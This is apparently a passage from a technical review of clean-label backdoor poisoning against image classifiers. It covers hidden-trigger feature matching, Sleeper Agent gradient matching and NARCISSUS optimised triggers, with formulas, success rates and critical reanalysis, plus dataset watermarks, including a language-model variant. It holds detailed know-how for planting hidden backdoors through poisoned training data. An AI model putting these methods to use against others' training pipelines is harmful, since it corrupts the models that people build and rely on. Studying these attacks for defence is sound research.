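Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced both attacks under close to the original conditions, then changed one part of the experiment at a time. The hidden-trigger victim was an AlexNet variant with a frozen feature extractor, and the label-consistent victim was a narrow ResNet trained from scratch. Each trial tested one patched image, so the percentages are shares of 100 trials, with standard errors of up to five points.

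| Condition | Hidden trigger | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced experiment | 69% | 86% |
| ResNet-18 victim | 18% | 80% |
| AlexNet surrogate, ResNet-18 victim | 2% | not applicable |
| Normalisation and augmentation in training | 11% | 1% |
| Perturbation bound of 8/255 | 59% | 10% |
| Patch of 5×5 pixels | 33% | 97% |

The hidden-trigger surrogate in the second row is presumably also ResNet-18, since the third row pairs the same victim with poisons from AlexNet. If so, the transfer gap for hidden triggers is 67 points when the surrogate stays fixed and the victim changes, but only 16 points when the victim stays fixed and the surrogate changes. Most of the fall from 69% to 2% therefore occurs because the victim is hard to poison even when the attacker has its feature extractor.

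To test more realistic transfer learning, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained the extractor on CIFAR-100, a dataset with different classes, and hidden-trigger success fell from 69% to 25%. They attribute the fall to the separate datasets, but they also replaced AlexNet with ResNet-18, on which the attack had reached only 18% without any change of dataset. The change of network may therefore explain the fall.

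For the standard benchmark, they limited both attacks to perturbations of at most 8/255 and, on CIFAR-10, a 5×5 patch. The fine-tuned CIFAR-10 victim models combined feature extractors from CIFAR-100 with a last layer trained on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. The CIFAR-10 models trained from scratch used all 50,000 images, with 500 poisons. The attacker had a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a VGG16 for Tiny-ImageNet.

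| Dataset | Victim | Hidden trigger | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuned, attacker has the extractor | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuned, unknown architectures | 9.5% | 6.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | From scratch, ResNet-18 (known architecture) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | From scratch, MobileNetV2 (unknown) | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | From scratch, VGG11 (unknown) | 1.0% | 2.0% |
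| Tiny-ImageNet | Fine-tuned, attacker has the extractor | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Fine-tuned, unknown architectures | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | From scratch, VGG16 (known architecture) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some of these successes are probably ordinary mistakes. The fine-tuned ResNet-18 had an accuracy of about 80% on CIFAR-10, so if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would predict any particular one about 2% of the time without poisoning. The paper's appendix gives different rates for the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 victims (2.0% and 4.0% for hidden triggers, 3.0% and 3.5% for the label-consistent attack), but neither set of rates shows a strong backdoor.

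The transfer gap for hidden triggers on fine-tuned CIFAR-10 victims is only 0.5 points because the attack hardly worked even with the attacker's own extractor. Increasing the number of poisons to 250, the number of images in the target class, did not help. Hidden triggers still succeeded in only 10% of trials, while a triggerless attack that matches the features of one chosen photograph rose from 22% to 93%. The optimisation could evidently match features in this setting, but it was harder to make the attack work on patched images that the attacker had not used.

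The two attacks fail for different reasons when the victim is trained from scratch. In the reproduction, the label-consistent attack worked on such victims, with success rates of 86% and 80%, but collapsed under augmentation or a tighter bound. Turner and colleagues had seen the same effect from augmentation. The hidden-trigger attack had never been shown to work without a frozen extractor.

### Re-tests and newer encoders

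Souri and colleagues raised the bound to 16/255, the value in the original hidden-trigger experiments, so a tighter bound could not explain the low success rates. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, trained victims from scratch and tested 1,000 patched images of the source class. The hidden-trigger ASR was 3.50% on ResNet-18, 3.76% on MobileNetV2 and 5.02% on VGG11. The label-consistent attack, with its patch faded to meet the same bound, reached 2.78%, 3.50% and 4.70% on the same three models.

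These results support their conclusion that the hidden-trigger attack needs a pretrained victim model that is fixed and known to the attacker. They also state that the attack works only on hand-picked class pairs, but the original results contradict this, since random and hand-picked ImageNet pairs gave almost the same ASR. Their own attack keeps the hidden patch but matches training gradients instead of features.

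After 2021, a close match on the surrogate could no longer count as evidence of a backdoor. Poisons can satisfy the attacker's objective almost perfectly and still fail to create a backdoor in a victim that learns its own features. Feature matching is still a threat to the many people who train a last layer on a public extractor, because an attacker can download the same one.

*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) offers only indirect evidence about feature-matching poisons on modern pretrained encoders. It examines synthetic-image detectors built on three frozen encoders, CLIP, DINOv2 and Swin. Small changes to test images, computed on one encoder, succeeded about 56% of the time between Swin and CLIP. Changes computed on DINOv2 succeeded 31% of the time on CLIP and 28% on Swin. Feature-matching poisons would also need to transfer between encoders, but these attacks involve no poisoning, so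 the results do not show how often a backdoor would follow.

*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) concerns a different threat, a backdoor in a pretrained vision encoder that activates when the victim fine-tunes the encoder. Feature matching is still used for speech. In *DRL-CLBA* (2026), the attacker poisons a speech classifier with samples whose features are close to those of triggered source recordings. The attacker computes these features with the target model's own extractor, an advantage Saha and colleagues also gave their attacker in 2019.

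## 2021–2022: hidden triggers made by matching gradients

Feature matching ties the poisons to one network's features, but a victim trained from scratch learns its own features. Sleeper Agent, which Souri and colleagues introduced in 2021, also keeps its coloured patch out of the training images, but its poisons are designed around their effect on the victim's training. It attacks image classifiers and is unrelated to the later language-model work of the same name.

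### The two-level problem

Suppose again that the attacker wants the finished victim to classify patched trucks as birds. Let x be a truck photograph, p the patch, y_t the label "bird", and F(·; θ) a network with weights θ. The attacker looks for small changes δ to some of the training images that

minimise E[L(F(x + p; θ(δ)), y_t)],

where L is the loss and the average runs over truck photographs. The weights θ(δ) are the ones that training produces from the altered data:

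θ(δ) = argmin Σ L(F(x_i + δ_i; θ), y_i).

Every label y_i is correct, most of the δ_i are zero, and none exceeds the perturbation bound. This is a bilevel problem because one minimisation is nested inside another. The attacker can influence the model's response to the patch only through the poisons' effect on the weights.

An exact solution would require the attacker to calculate how each pixel of each poison affects the final weights through thousands of training steps. MetaPoison, an earlier triggerless attack, approximated this by simulating a few steps at a time on 24 models. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated that MetaPoison needed as much computation as nearly 9,000 passes through the training data. They replaced the simulation with a condition on a single training step, and Souri and colleagues based their attack on that condition.

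### Matching gradients

Each training step moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. Let g_adv be the gradient for patched trucks with the label "bird". An attacker who could put mislabelled, patched trucks in the training set would produce this gradient directly. Let g_train be the average gradient of the poisons, which are birds with the label "bird". If the victim takes a step of size α on the poisons, the loss on patched trucks changes by about

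−α g_train · g_adv = −α ‖g_train‖ ‖g_adv‖ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. When the cosine is positive, the victim becomes more likely to classify patched trucks as birds, although it has never seen one. The attacker therefore alters the poisons to minimise

A = 1 − (g_train · g_adv) / (‖g_train‖ ‖g_adv‖).

A is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed.

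Suppose a network has only two weights and g_adv is (3, 4), which has length 5. An unaltered bird photograph has the gradient (4, −3). The dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so A is 1, and training on the photograph does not change the loss on patched trucks. The attacker then alters the photograph until its gradient is (4, 3). The dot product is now 24, the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, and A falls to 0.04. With a step size of 0.01, one training step on this poison lowers the loss on patched trucks by about 0.24.

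Not every poison's gradient has to align well with the target gradient, because the objective uses the average of the poisons' gradients. For example, if the target gradient points in the direction (3, 4), poison gradients of (6, 0) and (2, 6) have cosines of 0.60 and 0.95 with it, while their average, (4, 3), has a cosine of 0.96.

The formula is accurate only for small steps. If g_adv changes by at most K for each unit that the weights move, a step is certain to lower the attacker's loss when

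αK < 2 cos φ ‖g_adv‖ / ‖g_train‖.

Geiping and colleagues prove a result of this kind, although their printed condition inverts the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, apparently by mistake. They conclude that if the gradients stay aligned throughout training, the victim approaches a point where the attacker's loss stops falling.

The alignment is a strong assumption because the attacker measures it at one set of weights, while the victim passes through many others. In the proof, g_train also covers the whole training set, most of which is clean. Geiping and colleagues therefore tracked the cosine while a ResNet-18 trained. On clean data, it turned negative after an early phase, so ordinary training worked against the attacker. On poisoned data, its average stayed positive in every epoch (pass through the training set).

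### How this differs from matching features

For the last layer of a classifier, the gradient from one image is the product of two lists of numbers: the errors e (predicted probabilities minus the correct label) and the features f. The cosine between the gradients of two images is then

cos(e, e′) × cos(f, f′).

A poison with the features of a patched truck makes the second factor large, so feature matching can work when the victim trains only the last layer. Gradient matching covers the weights of every layer, including the layers that form the features.

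Geiping and colleagues tested the two objectives within one framework, on victims trained from scratch. Each attack aimed to make the victim misclassify a single chosen photograph. With a ResNet-18, 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a bound of 16/255, gradient matching succeeded in 90.00% of trials, plain feature matching in 1.25%, and the Bullseye Polytope version of feature matching in 3.75%. On a six-layer network with a bound of 32/255, the rates were 86.25% for gradient matching, 52.50% for plain feature matching and 78.75% for Bullseye Polytope. Feature matching therefore loses most of its effect in the deeper network.

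### From one photograph to a class

A backdoor has to work on photographs the attacker has never seen. Souri and colleagues averaged g_adv over many truck photographs from the training data and placed the patch at random positions. This basic version reached an ASR of 33.95% on ResNet-18, compared with 19.25% when the patch was always in the bottom right corner.

The objective A ignores the length of a poison's gradient, but that length affects how much the poison changes the victim. In the two-weight example, a poison with the gradient (0.4, 0.3) has the same cosine of 0.96 but lowers the attacker's loss by 0.024 instead of 0.24. Souri and colleagues therefore chose to alter the target-class photographs with the largest gradients on the surrogate, which tend to be those the network fits badly. Turner and colleagues had created such images with adversarial perturbations, whereas Sleeper Agent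 picks them from the data.

Another weakness was that the surrogate starts out trained on clean data, while the victim will train on poisoned data and pass through different weights. Souri and colleagues periodically paused the optimisation, retrained the surrogate on the clean images and the current poisons, and resumed with the new weights.

| Version, on ResNet-18 with 500 poisons | ASR |
|---|---|
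| Patch in a fixed corner | 19.25% |
| Patch at random positions | 33.95% |
| Random positions and retraining | 59.42% |
| Random positions and selected images | 63.49% |
| Random positions, retraining and selected images | 85.27% |

Retraining and selection each add 25 to 30 percentage points to the ASR on their own, and 51 together. With selected images, the ASR rose from 70.66% after two rounds of retraining to 85.27% after four, but only to 86.48% after eight.

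Souri and colleagues also used augmentation while computing the poisons, but did not test its contribution separately. Geiping and colleagues tested that contribution for their triggerless attack. The attack succeeded in every trial when neither the attacker nor the victim used augmentation, and in 32.50% of trials when only the victim did. A perturbation computed for exact pixel positions can lose its effect when the victim crops or flips the image. When the attacker applied random crops and flips at every optimisation step, success against the augmenting victim rose to 91.25%.

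### Results on a known architecture

In the main CIFAR-10 test, Souri and colleagues altered 500 photographs by at most 16/255 and used an 8×8-pixel patch, which covers 6.25% of the image. When the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim, the attack success rate (ASR) was 85.27% on ResNet-18, 72.92% on MobileNetV2 and 75.15% on VGG11, and accuracy on clean images fell by no more than 0.3 points. The patch almost never fooled a ResNet-18 trained on clean data, as expected for a patch that the attacker does not optimise. Nearly all of the 85.27% is therefore a response learned from the poisoned photographs.

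Most ResNet-18 trials exceeded 95%, so a minority of class pairs must have done much worse to pull the average down. Souri and colleagues suggest that a large object can dominate the image even when the patch is present. In a second test, the success rates were 78.84% on ResNet-18, 75.96% on MobileNetV2 and 86.60% on VGG11, so VGG11 moved from second place to first. A ten-point difference between two victim architectures is therefore weak evidence that one is harder to poison.

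The attack needs far more poisons than the 25 in the *NARCISSUS* example.

| Poisons | Share of CIFAR-10 | Share of target class | ASR on ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 1% | 24.71% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 2% | 49.76% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 5% | 72.48% |
| 400 | 0.8% | 8% | 81.44% |
| 500 | 1% | 10% | 85.27% |

It also depends on the perturbation bound. With 500 poisons, the ASR was 63.31% at 12/255 and 37.32% at 8/255.

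Another test supports the idea that the poisons act through their gradients rather than by resembling the trigger. Souri and colleagues drew the poisons from all ten classes, each with its correct label. The ASR was 41.90% with 500 poisons and 66.51% with 1,500. Evidently, a correctly labelled ship can help move the weights towards classifying patched trucks as birds.

### Results on unknown architectures

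Souri and colleagues tested transfer with either a single surrogate or an ensemble, a group of surrogates whose gradients the attacker combines. All the tests below used CIFAR-10 and a 1% budget. Those with an ensemble or the ResNet-18 surrogate used a bound of 16/255.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, same architecture as victim | 85.27% | 72.92% | 75.15% |
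| One ResNet-18 | – | 29.10% | 31.96% |
| One VGG11 | 57.47% | – | – |
| MobileNetV2 and ResNet-34, two of each | 70.30% | – | 46.48% |
| Four models, victim's architecture excluded | 63.11% | 42.40% | 55.28% |
| Six models, victim's architecture included | 68.46% | 67.28% | 85.37% |

In the fifth row, the attacker used the two architectures in the column headings other than the victim's. The original table also includes an average for each row, but some averages do not match their entries. For the single ResNet-18, the listed average is 29.86%, but the two rates average 30.53%.

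With the victim held fixed, and a single surrogate of its own architecture as the baseline, the transfer gaps are as follows.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model of another architecture | 27.80 points | 43.82 points | 43.19 points |
| Four models of the two other architectures | 22.16 points | 30.52 points | 19.87 points |

The ensemble narrows the gap for every victim but does not close it. Measured instead against the six-model ensemble that includes the victim's architecture, the gaps are 5.35, 24.88 and 30.09 points. Both sides of this comparison are ensembles, although they differ in size. With either baseline, an attacker who does not know that the victim is a MobileNetV2 loses more than 24 points.

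Transfer between two architectures also depends on the direction. Poisons from VGG11 reached 57.47% on ResNet-18, while poisons from ResNet-18 reached only 31.96% on VGG11.

It is harder to say why the ensembles did better. Souri and colleagues retrained the single ResNet-18 surrogate four times but did not retrain the ensembles, which contained more models and more architectures. Retraining raises the ASR on a known architecture, so retrained ensembles might have done better still. But retraining might also fit the poisons more closely to ResNet-18 and harm transfer. Testing poisons made with a single surrogate that had not been retrained on MobileNetV2 and VGG11 victims would have helped to separate these explanations.

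*Witches' Brew* separates two of them for the triggerless attack. Geiping and colleagues used a 1% budget and a bound of 8/255.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two each of ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11 | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Adding more copies of ResNet-18 to the ensemble made the attack more successful against ResNet-18 but not against VGG11. Success against VGG11 rose only when the ensemble included other architectures. Because VGG11 was one of them, the table does not show how much variety alone would help against an architecture missing from the ensemble.

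Geiping and colleagues also tested their attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a classifier on images a customer uploads and whose design they did not know. The attack targeted a single photograph and used no trigger. They uploaded ImageNet with 0.1% of the images poisoned, using a ResNet-18 surrogate and a looser bound of 32/255. The attacker's label was the top answer for the chosen photograph in one of five runs and among the top five answers in every run.

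### ImageNet

Souri and colleagues poisoned 500 ImageNet photographs, about 0.05% of the set, with changes bounded by 16/255. The attack success rate was 44.00% on ResNet-18 and 41.00% on MobileNetV2, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. The ResNet-18 rate fell to 22.00% without retraining, to 27.33% with 250 poisons, and to 28.00% with the bound reduced to 8/255.

The 500 photographs are about 38% of a class of 1,300. The attacker knew the victim's architecture in every ImageNet test, so these results don't measure how much less effective the attack is on an unknown architecture.

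Li, Bai and colleagues (2022) compared Sleeper Agent with their own method in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*. They poisoned 10% of the training images and trained ResNet-18 victims. Sleeper Agent's ASR was 70.60% on CIFAR-10 but 6.00% on images from 50 ImageNet classes, reduced to 64×64 pixels. The ImageNet set had 500 training images per class and 2,500 poisons, so most of the poisons must have come from outside the target class, which also weakened the attack in Souri and colleagues' own test. All the ImageNet rates in the comparison are multiples of 2%, which suggests that Li and colleagues used only 50 test images and that the attack succeeded on three of them.

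### Scope, data and cost

Sleeper Agent is source-specific, and Souri and colleagues did not report a version that converts all nine other classes.

The attacker also has the victim's training data. The basic method does not strictly require all of it because, as Geiping and colleagues point out, the optimisation uses only the images to be poisoned and the weights of a trained network. Retraining the surrogate, however, uses the whole poisoned training set. In the "black-box" results, therefore, the attacker knows the victim's training data but not its architecture.

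These results provide less evidence about unknown training procedures, because Souri and colleagues used largely the same training settings for surrogates and victims, though the CIFAR-10 victims trained for twice as many epochs. When they changed the training procedure of a ResNet-18 victim, the attack success rate fell from 85.27% to 69.75% with mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and to 52.83% with adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to fool it. Differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single example, cut the success rate to 13.14% but also reduced clean accuracy to 70.00%.

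The attack is also limited by the compute it needs. On CIFAR-10, the attacker trains the surrogate once and retrains it four times, for 40 epochs each time. That takes 200 epochs, compared with 80 for the victim, not counting the optimisation of the poisons. An ensemble of four retrained models takes 800 epochs. The triggerless attack needs much less compute because it uses one fixed network. Geiping and colleagues could poison ImageNet in less than four GPU-hours with a publicly available model.

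### Marking datasets

A dataset owner can use the same mathematics to find out who has trained on the data. Li and colleagues formulated this as a two-level optimization problem in 2022. Their trigger makes a model's answers wrong but unpredictable, so nobody can use it to force a particular answer. Their main experiments used ResNet-18.

In *Data Taggants*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) used gradient matching and tested it on unfamiliar architectures. The dataset's owner makes ten secret "keys", each an image of random noise with a randomly chosen label. For each key, the owner takes ordinary photographs that already have the key's label and alters them so that their training gradient matches the key's. The owner then publishes the dataset with 0.1% of its images altered. Because a key is a complete image rather than a pattern added to other images, the method is closer to the attack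 on a single photograph than to a backdoor.

To check a suspect model, the owner counts the keys whose label is among the model's ten most likely answers. An ImageNet model has 1,000 classes, so a model that wasn't trained on the altered data has a 1% chance of a match on each key. With ten keys, the chance of at least one match is about 9.6%, and the chance of at least six is about 2 in 10 billion.

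The main victims were DeiT models, which are vision transformers. When owner and victim both used DeiT-small with the more complex of two augmentations, 87.5% of the keys matched. This fell to 32.5% when the owner used the simpler augmentation instead. When both used the simpler augmentation, 100% of the keys matched, but only 15.0% did when the owner used the more complex one. A mismatch in training procedure can thus remove most of the effect even when the architecture is the same.

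Bouaziz and colleagues kept the simpler augmentation for the owner when they varied the architecture, so every figure below includes that mismatch.

| Victim | Same architecture | Other sizes in the same family | Other family |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-medium | 47.5% | 52.5–60.0% | 10.0% |
| DeiT-small | 32.5% | 22.5–37.5% | 10.0% |
| DeiT-tiny | 12.5% | 10.0–12.5% | 7.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 37.5% | 12.5–15.0% | 12.5% |
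| ResNet-34 | 30.0% | 52.5–62.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 55.0% | 22.5–55.0% | 10.0% |

Within a family, another size sometimes worked better than the victim's own architecture, so some of the transfer gaps are negative. Between families, the gaps run from 5 to 45 points, and the matches drop to about one key in ten. Bouaziz and colleagues call the method robust even in this worst case, but acknowledge that the results between families are less conclusive. Matching one key in ten is weak evidence against any single model, because about one innocent model in ten would do so by chance. They combine p-values as if the four victims were independent tests, but all four received the same noise images, and innocent networks may respond to noise in similar ways.

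*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to text. The owner wants a language model to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, neither of which appears in the training data. Tokens (words or parts of words) cannot be changed by small amounts as pixels can, so the owner optimises the probability of each possible token at each position, then samples the text from those probabilities. The resulting poisons were gibberish, and an ordinary text-quality filter caught all of them.

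The transfer test used models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. For a victim of the smallest size, the p-value was about 8 × 10⁻⁴ with the smallest surrogate, 2 × 10⁻⁷ with the middle one and 3 × 10⁻¹¹ with the largest, which did best. But there were only four secrets, each with a one-token response, and one, two and three matches out of four would produce these p-values, so the ranking rests on a difference of one match at each step. All the models also shared a basic design and a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues warn that the poisons may not transfer to a model with a different tokenizer.

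## 2022–2023: triggers optimised from target-class and out-of-distribution data

The label-consistent attack, feature matching and gradient matching all begin with a trigger that the attacker picks by hand, then use the surrogate to help make the victim learn it. In *NARCISSUS*, Zeng and colleagues instead used the surrogate to compute the trigger. They argue that a hand-picked pattern has no connection with the target class, so a victim needs many poisons before it associates the two.

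They also wanted an attack that needs less data, because earlier attacks usually trained their surrogates on every class in the victim's task. In their scenario, the victim pools data from many contributors, as a company might when it collects face photographs from its users. A contributor can alter their own pictures but cannot see anyone else's, and may not know who else is in the dataset. The contributor knows that the task is face recognition and can download other faces from the web. These downloads are out-of-distribution data, meaning public data that relate to the task but share no classes with the victim's training set.

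### Computing the trigger

Suppose the attacker had the finished victim model f and wanted it to classify triggered images as birds. The attacker would look for a single pattern δ that solves

minimise Σ L(f(x + δ), t), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over photographs x of the target class t, L is the loss and ε is the perturbation bound, 16/255 in the main experiments. A low loss means that the model is confident the picture shows a bird, so the solution is the pattern that most increases its confidence across all the bird photographs. The label-consistent attack does the reverse. It computes a separate change for each photograph, and each change raises the loss.

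The victim model has not been trained yet, so the attacker optimises the trigger on the surrogate, starting from a blank pattern. At each step, the attacker averages the gradient of the loss over a batch of bird photographs, adjusts the pattern slightly to lower the loss, and clips any pixel change that exceeds the bound. The attacker then adds the finished pattern to a few randomly chosen bird photographs. The optimisation uses no images of other classes, such as trucks or ships, so the trigger is not tied to one source class.

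The earlier linear classifier shows why a computed pattern is stronger than an arbitrary one. Each step moves δ by a multiple of (1 − p)w, where w is the list of the surrogate's weights and p is its confidence in the target class. After enough steps, every pixel change reaches the bound, at +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative. The trigger then adds

w·δ = ε Σ|wᵢ|

to the score of any image. If each of the 3,072 weights for a CIFAR-10 image has a size of 0.01, the trigger adds 3,072 × 0.01 × 16/255, or about 1.93. A random pattern of the same strength would typically change the score by only about 0.03, because most of its contributions cancel out.

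An increase of 1.93 multiplies the odds of the target class by about 7. If a model trained without poisoned data gives a truck a 2% chance of being a bird, the trigger raises that to 12%. Tripling the trigger at test time, as Zeng and colleagues did, triples its contribution to the score, which multiplies the odds by about 325 and raises the chance to 87%. Magnification can turn a pattern that rarely makes a clean model predict the target class into one that usually does, at least when the model has the same weights as the surrogate.

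### Training the surrogate

Zeng and colleagues first trained the surrogate to classify the out-of-distribution images, then trained it for five more rounds on target-class images alone. The first stage gives it general visual features, such as edges and textures, and the second adapts those features to the target class. Training on both sets together gave similar attack success, but with two stages, an attacker who wants a new target class can reuse the first stage instead of starting again.

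They tested three tasks, each with a different source of out-of-distribution images.

| Victim's dataset | Classes | Target class | Surrogate's out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Bird | Tiny-ImageNet |
| PubFig, photographs of public figures | 83 | One celebrity | CelebA, another set of celebrity faces |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | Bullfrog | Caltech-256, a set of object photographs |

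These datasets contain some of the same kinds of objects. Tiny-ImageNet has no class called "bird", but it does have geese, albatrosses, black storks and king penguins. Caltech-256 has frogs. The surrogates were therefore trained on close relatives of the target class in the first stage. The attack might work less well if the target class had no close relatives in public data.

The target-class photographs, on the other hand, come from the victim's own dataset. Only the data for the other classes are mismatched.

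In the abstract of the 2022 preprint, Zeng and colleagues write that the attack relies only on knowledge of representative target-class examples, and they do not mention the public images. The abstract of the refereed version, published at a computer-security conference in November 2023, lists both resources. The main claims about poison budgets and stealth are the same in both abstracts. The experimental figures below come from the preprint.

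A later attack, *DFB* (2023), tries to work without even the target-class photographs. The attacker knows what the target class is but has no images from the victim's training set, and uses public out-of-distribution data instead.

### Results with very few poisons

Zeng and colleagues compared their trigger with earlier clean-label attacks at budgets far below those in the original papers. All the victims were ResNet-18 models trained from scratch with standard augmentation, and every attack that needed a surrogate also used a ResNet-18. The rates are averages over three runs.

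| Attack | CIFAR-10, 25 poisons | PubFig, 3 poisons | Tiny-ImageNet, 50 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised trigger | 97.36% | 99.89% | 85.81% |
| Sleeper Agent (source-specific) | 6.00% | 0.00% | 4.00% |
| Feature matching (source-specific) | 4.87% | 0.00% | 2.51% |
| Label-consistent | 3.21% | 0.15% | 1.72% |
| *BadNets* patch, correct labels | 2.60% | 0.00% | 0.23% |
| Blended pattern, correct labels | 1.40% | 1.55% | 0.52% |

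Sleeper Agent and feature matching were tested on the easier task of converting one source class, while the other rows cover every non-target class. They also used surrogates trained on all the victim's classes. The optimised trigger had a far higher success rate with less information about the data. The paper reports a rate about 30 to 64 times higher than those of existing clean-label attacks, but this range leaves out the source-specific rates, and the ratio to Sleeper Agent's rate on CIFAR-10 is about 16.

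The low rates in the other rows show that those attacks fail at a poison budget where the optimised trigger succeeds, not that they never work. Sleeper Agent had worked well with 20 times as many poisons, and the label-consistent attack had worked for some target classes with three times as many, on victims trained without augmentation.

With more poisoned images, the older triggers also worked, but they damaged the target class. When Zeng and colleagues poisoned 70% of the birds, the label-consistent, *BadNets* and blended attacks all had success rates above 90%. However, the victim model's accuracy on clean birds fell from 94% to around 85%, while its accuracy on every other class stayed above 89%, a difference that a victim could notice by checking each class separately. The optimised trigger needed only 0.5% of the birds to be poisoned and left accuracy on clean birds largely intact.

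The figure of 0.5% of the target class, which both abstracts give as the amount an attacker needs, applies only to CIFAR-10. The share is larger in the two datasets with more classes. Tiny-ImageNet has 500 training images per class, so 50 poisoned images are 10% of the target class, bullfrog, although they are still 0.05% of the whole training set. PubFig has 12,454 images of 83 people, an average of 150 each, so three poisoned images are about 2% of a typical person's photographs.

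Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons why three face photographs were enough. Faces vary less than the objects in the other datasets, so it may be easier to find a pattern that points to one person without clashing with the features of the others. The PubFig images are also larger, at 224×224 pixels, which gives the pattern more room.

At test time, their trigger is similar in overall size to a patch, although they describe it as smaller than competing triggers. They base this on the change to each pixel, which is at most 48/255 for their trigger but can be the full range for a patch. However, a patch covers only a corner of the image. On CIFAR-10, changing all 3,072 colour values by 48/255 would give an l2 norm of 10.4, with the full range counted as 1. Changing all 192 values in an 8×8 patch by the full range would give a norm of 13.9, but a real patch changes most values by less.

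Reducing the training bound to 2/255 cut the ASR to 30.6%, with a margin of about eight points. That rate is still well above those of the other clean-label attacks at the same number of poisons.

All the CIFAR-10 results have "bird" as the target, and averaging over three runs does not show how much the rate varies between classes.

### Nine pairs of surrogate and victim

Zeng and colleagues tested mismatched architectures on CIFAR-10 by using ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B0 and GoogLeNet as both surrogates and victims, with 25 poisoned images in each victim's training set. GoogLeNet is an older network that analyses each image at several scales at once.

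| Victim | GoogLeNet surrogate | ResNet-18 surrogate | EfficientNet-B0 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.50% | 97.36% | 82.05% |
| GoogLeNet | 100.00% | 99.55% | 100.00% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 100.00% | 99.97% | 87.82% |

The original table does not make clear whether its rows are surrogates or victims. They must be surrogates, because only then do the results match the paper's statement that GoogLeNet is the best surrogate for every victim, with one tie. If the rows were victims, the best surrogate for ResNet-18 would be EfficientNet-B0. In the table here, the columns are the surrogates.

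The three pairs with a shared architecture average 95.06%, and the six mixed pairs average 96.85%. These averages are the same whether the table's rows are the surrogates or the victims. A mismatch in architecture therefore did not weaken the attack on average. In the equivalent test with one surrogate, Sleeper Agent's poisons had lost between 28 and 44 points.

Results for individual victims varied somewhat around the average. For a ResNet-18 victim, an EfficientNet-B0 surrogate gave 82.05% instead of 97.36%, a transfer gap of 15.31 points. For an EfficientNet-B0 victim, a surrogate of the same architecture was the worst choice, and both alternatives did about 12 points better. For a GoogLeNet victim, the gap was 0.45 points with a ResNet-18 surrogate and zero with an EfficientNet-B0 surrogate.

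Six of the nine rates are 99.5% or higher, so any differences between model pairs would be hard to see. If one pair needed only five poisons and another needed twenty, both could still score nearly 100% with 25. A test with fewer poisons, or with a weaker trigger at test time, would have detected a transfer gap more reliably. The table is good evidence that the attack transfers between these architectures under the conditions tested, but weaker evidence that architecture makes no difference.

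Zeng and colleagues conclude that a surrogate's performance on the learning task matters more than its similarity to the victim. They argue that a more accurate surrogate has better features for telling the classes apart, so its trigger captures more of what defines the target class. As evidence, they note that GoogLeNet was the most accurate of the three architectures when trained the same way. The largest network, ResNet-18, was not the best surrogate, so size alone doesn't explain which surrogate works best.

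Three architectures are too few to support the conclusion. Even if accuracy had nothing to do with the attack, the most accurate network would have a one-in-three chance of being the best surrogate. The preprint does not list the three accuracies, so readers cannot check whether the other two networks also fall in the expected order. Averaged over the three victims, the GoogLeNet surrogate reached 99.83%, ResNet-18 reached 98.96% and EfficientNet-B0 reached 89.96%. The first two are too close to rank, and EfficientNet-B0's lower result could be due to its design as much as its accuracy. Training a single architecture to several levels of accuracy would have separated these explanations.

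The paper also tests a training method meant to resist poisoning. A trigger from a ResNet-18 surrogate reached 100% on a WideResNet-16-1 before the method's final corrective stage. This adds a fourth victim architecture, though it is also a residual network and closely related to the surrogate. All the models in the paper are convolutional networks, which build their features from small neighbouring regions of an image, so the results do not extend to vision transformers.

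### Changing the surrogate's data

Zeng and colleagues also varied how long the surrogate trained on birds after it had learned Tiny-ImageNet. The surrogate and victim were both ResNet-18, and the attacker computed each trigger in 1,000 steps.

| Rounds of training on birds | ASR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85.88% |
| 1 | 90.61% |
| 5 | 97.36% |
| 10 | 85.74% |
| 15 | 83.80% |

The surrogate in the first row had not trained on any CIFAR-10 images, yet its trigger worked far better than any earlier clean-label attack at this budget. The attacker still used bird photographs to compute the pattern. Most of the attack's strength therefore does not depend on the surrogate having learned the victim's classes.

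Zeng and colleagues suggest that the fall after five rounds happens because the surrogate overfits. The linear model supports the same explanation, because each step of the trigger calculation is proportional to 1 − p. A surrogate trained only on birds can lower its loss by predicting "bird" for every input. Once p is close to 1 for every bird photograph, the gradient almost vanishes and gives the attacker little information about which pattern to use.

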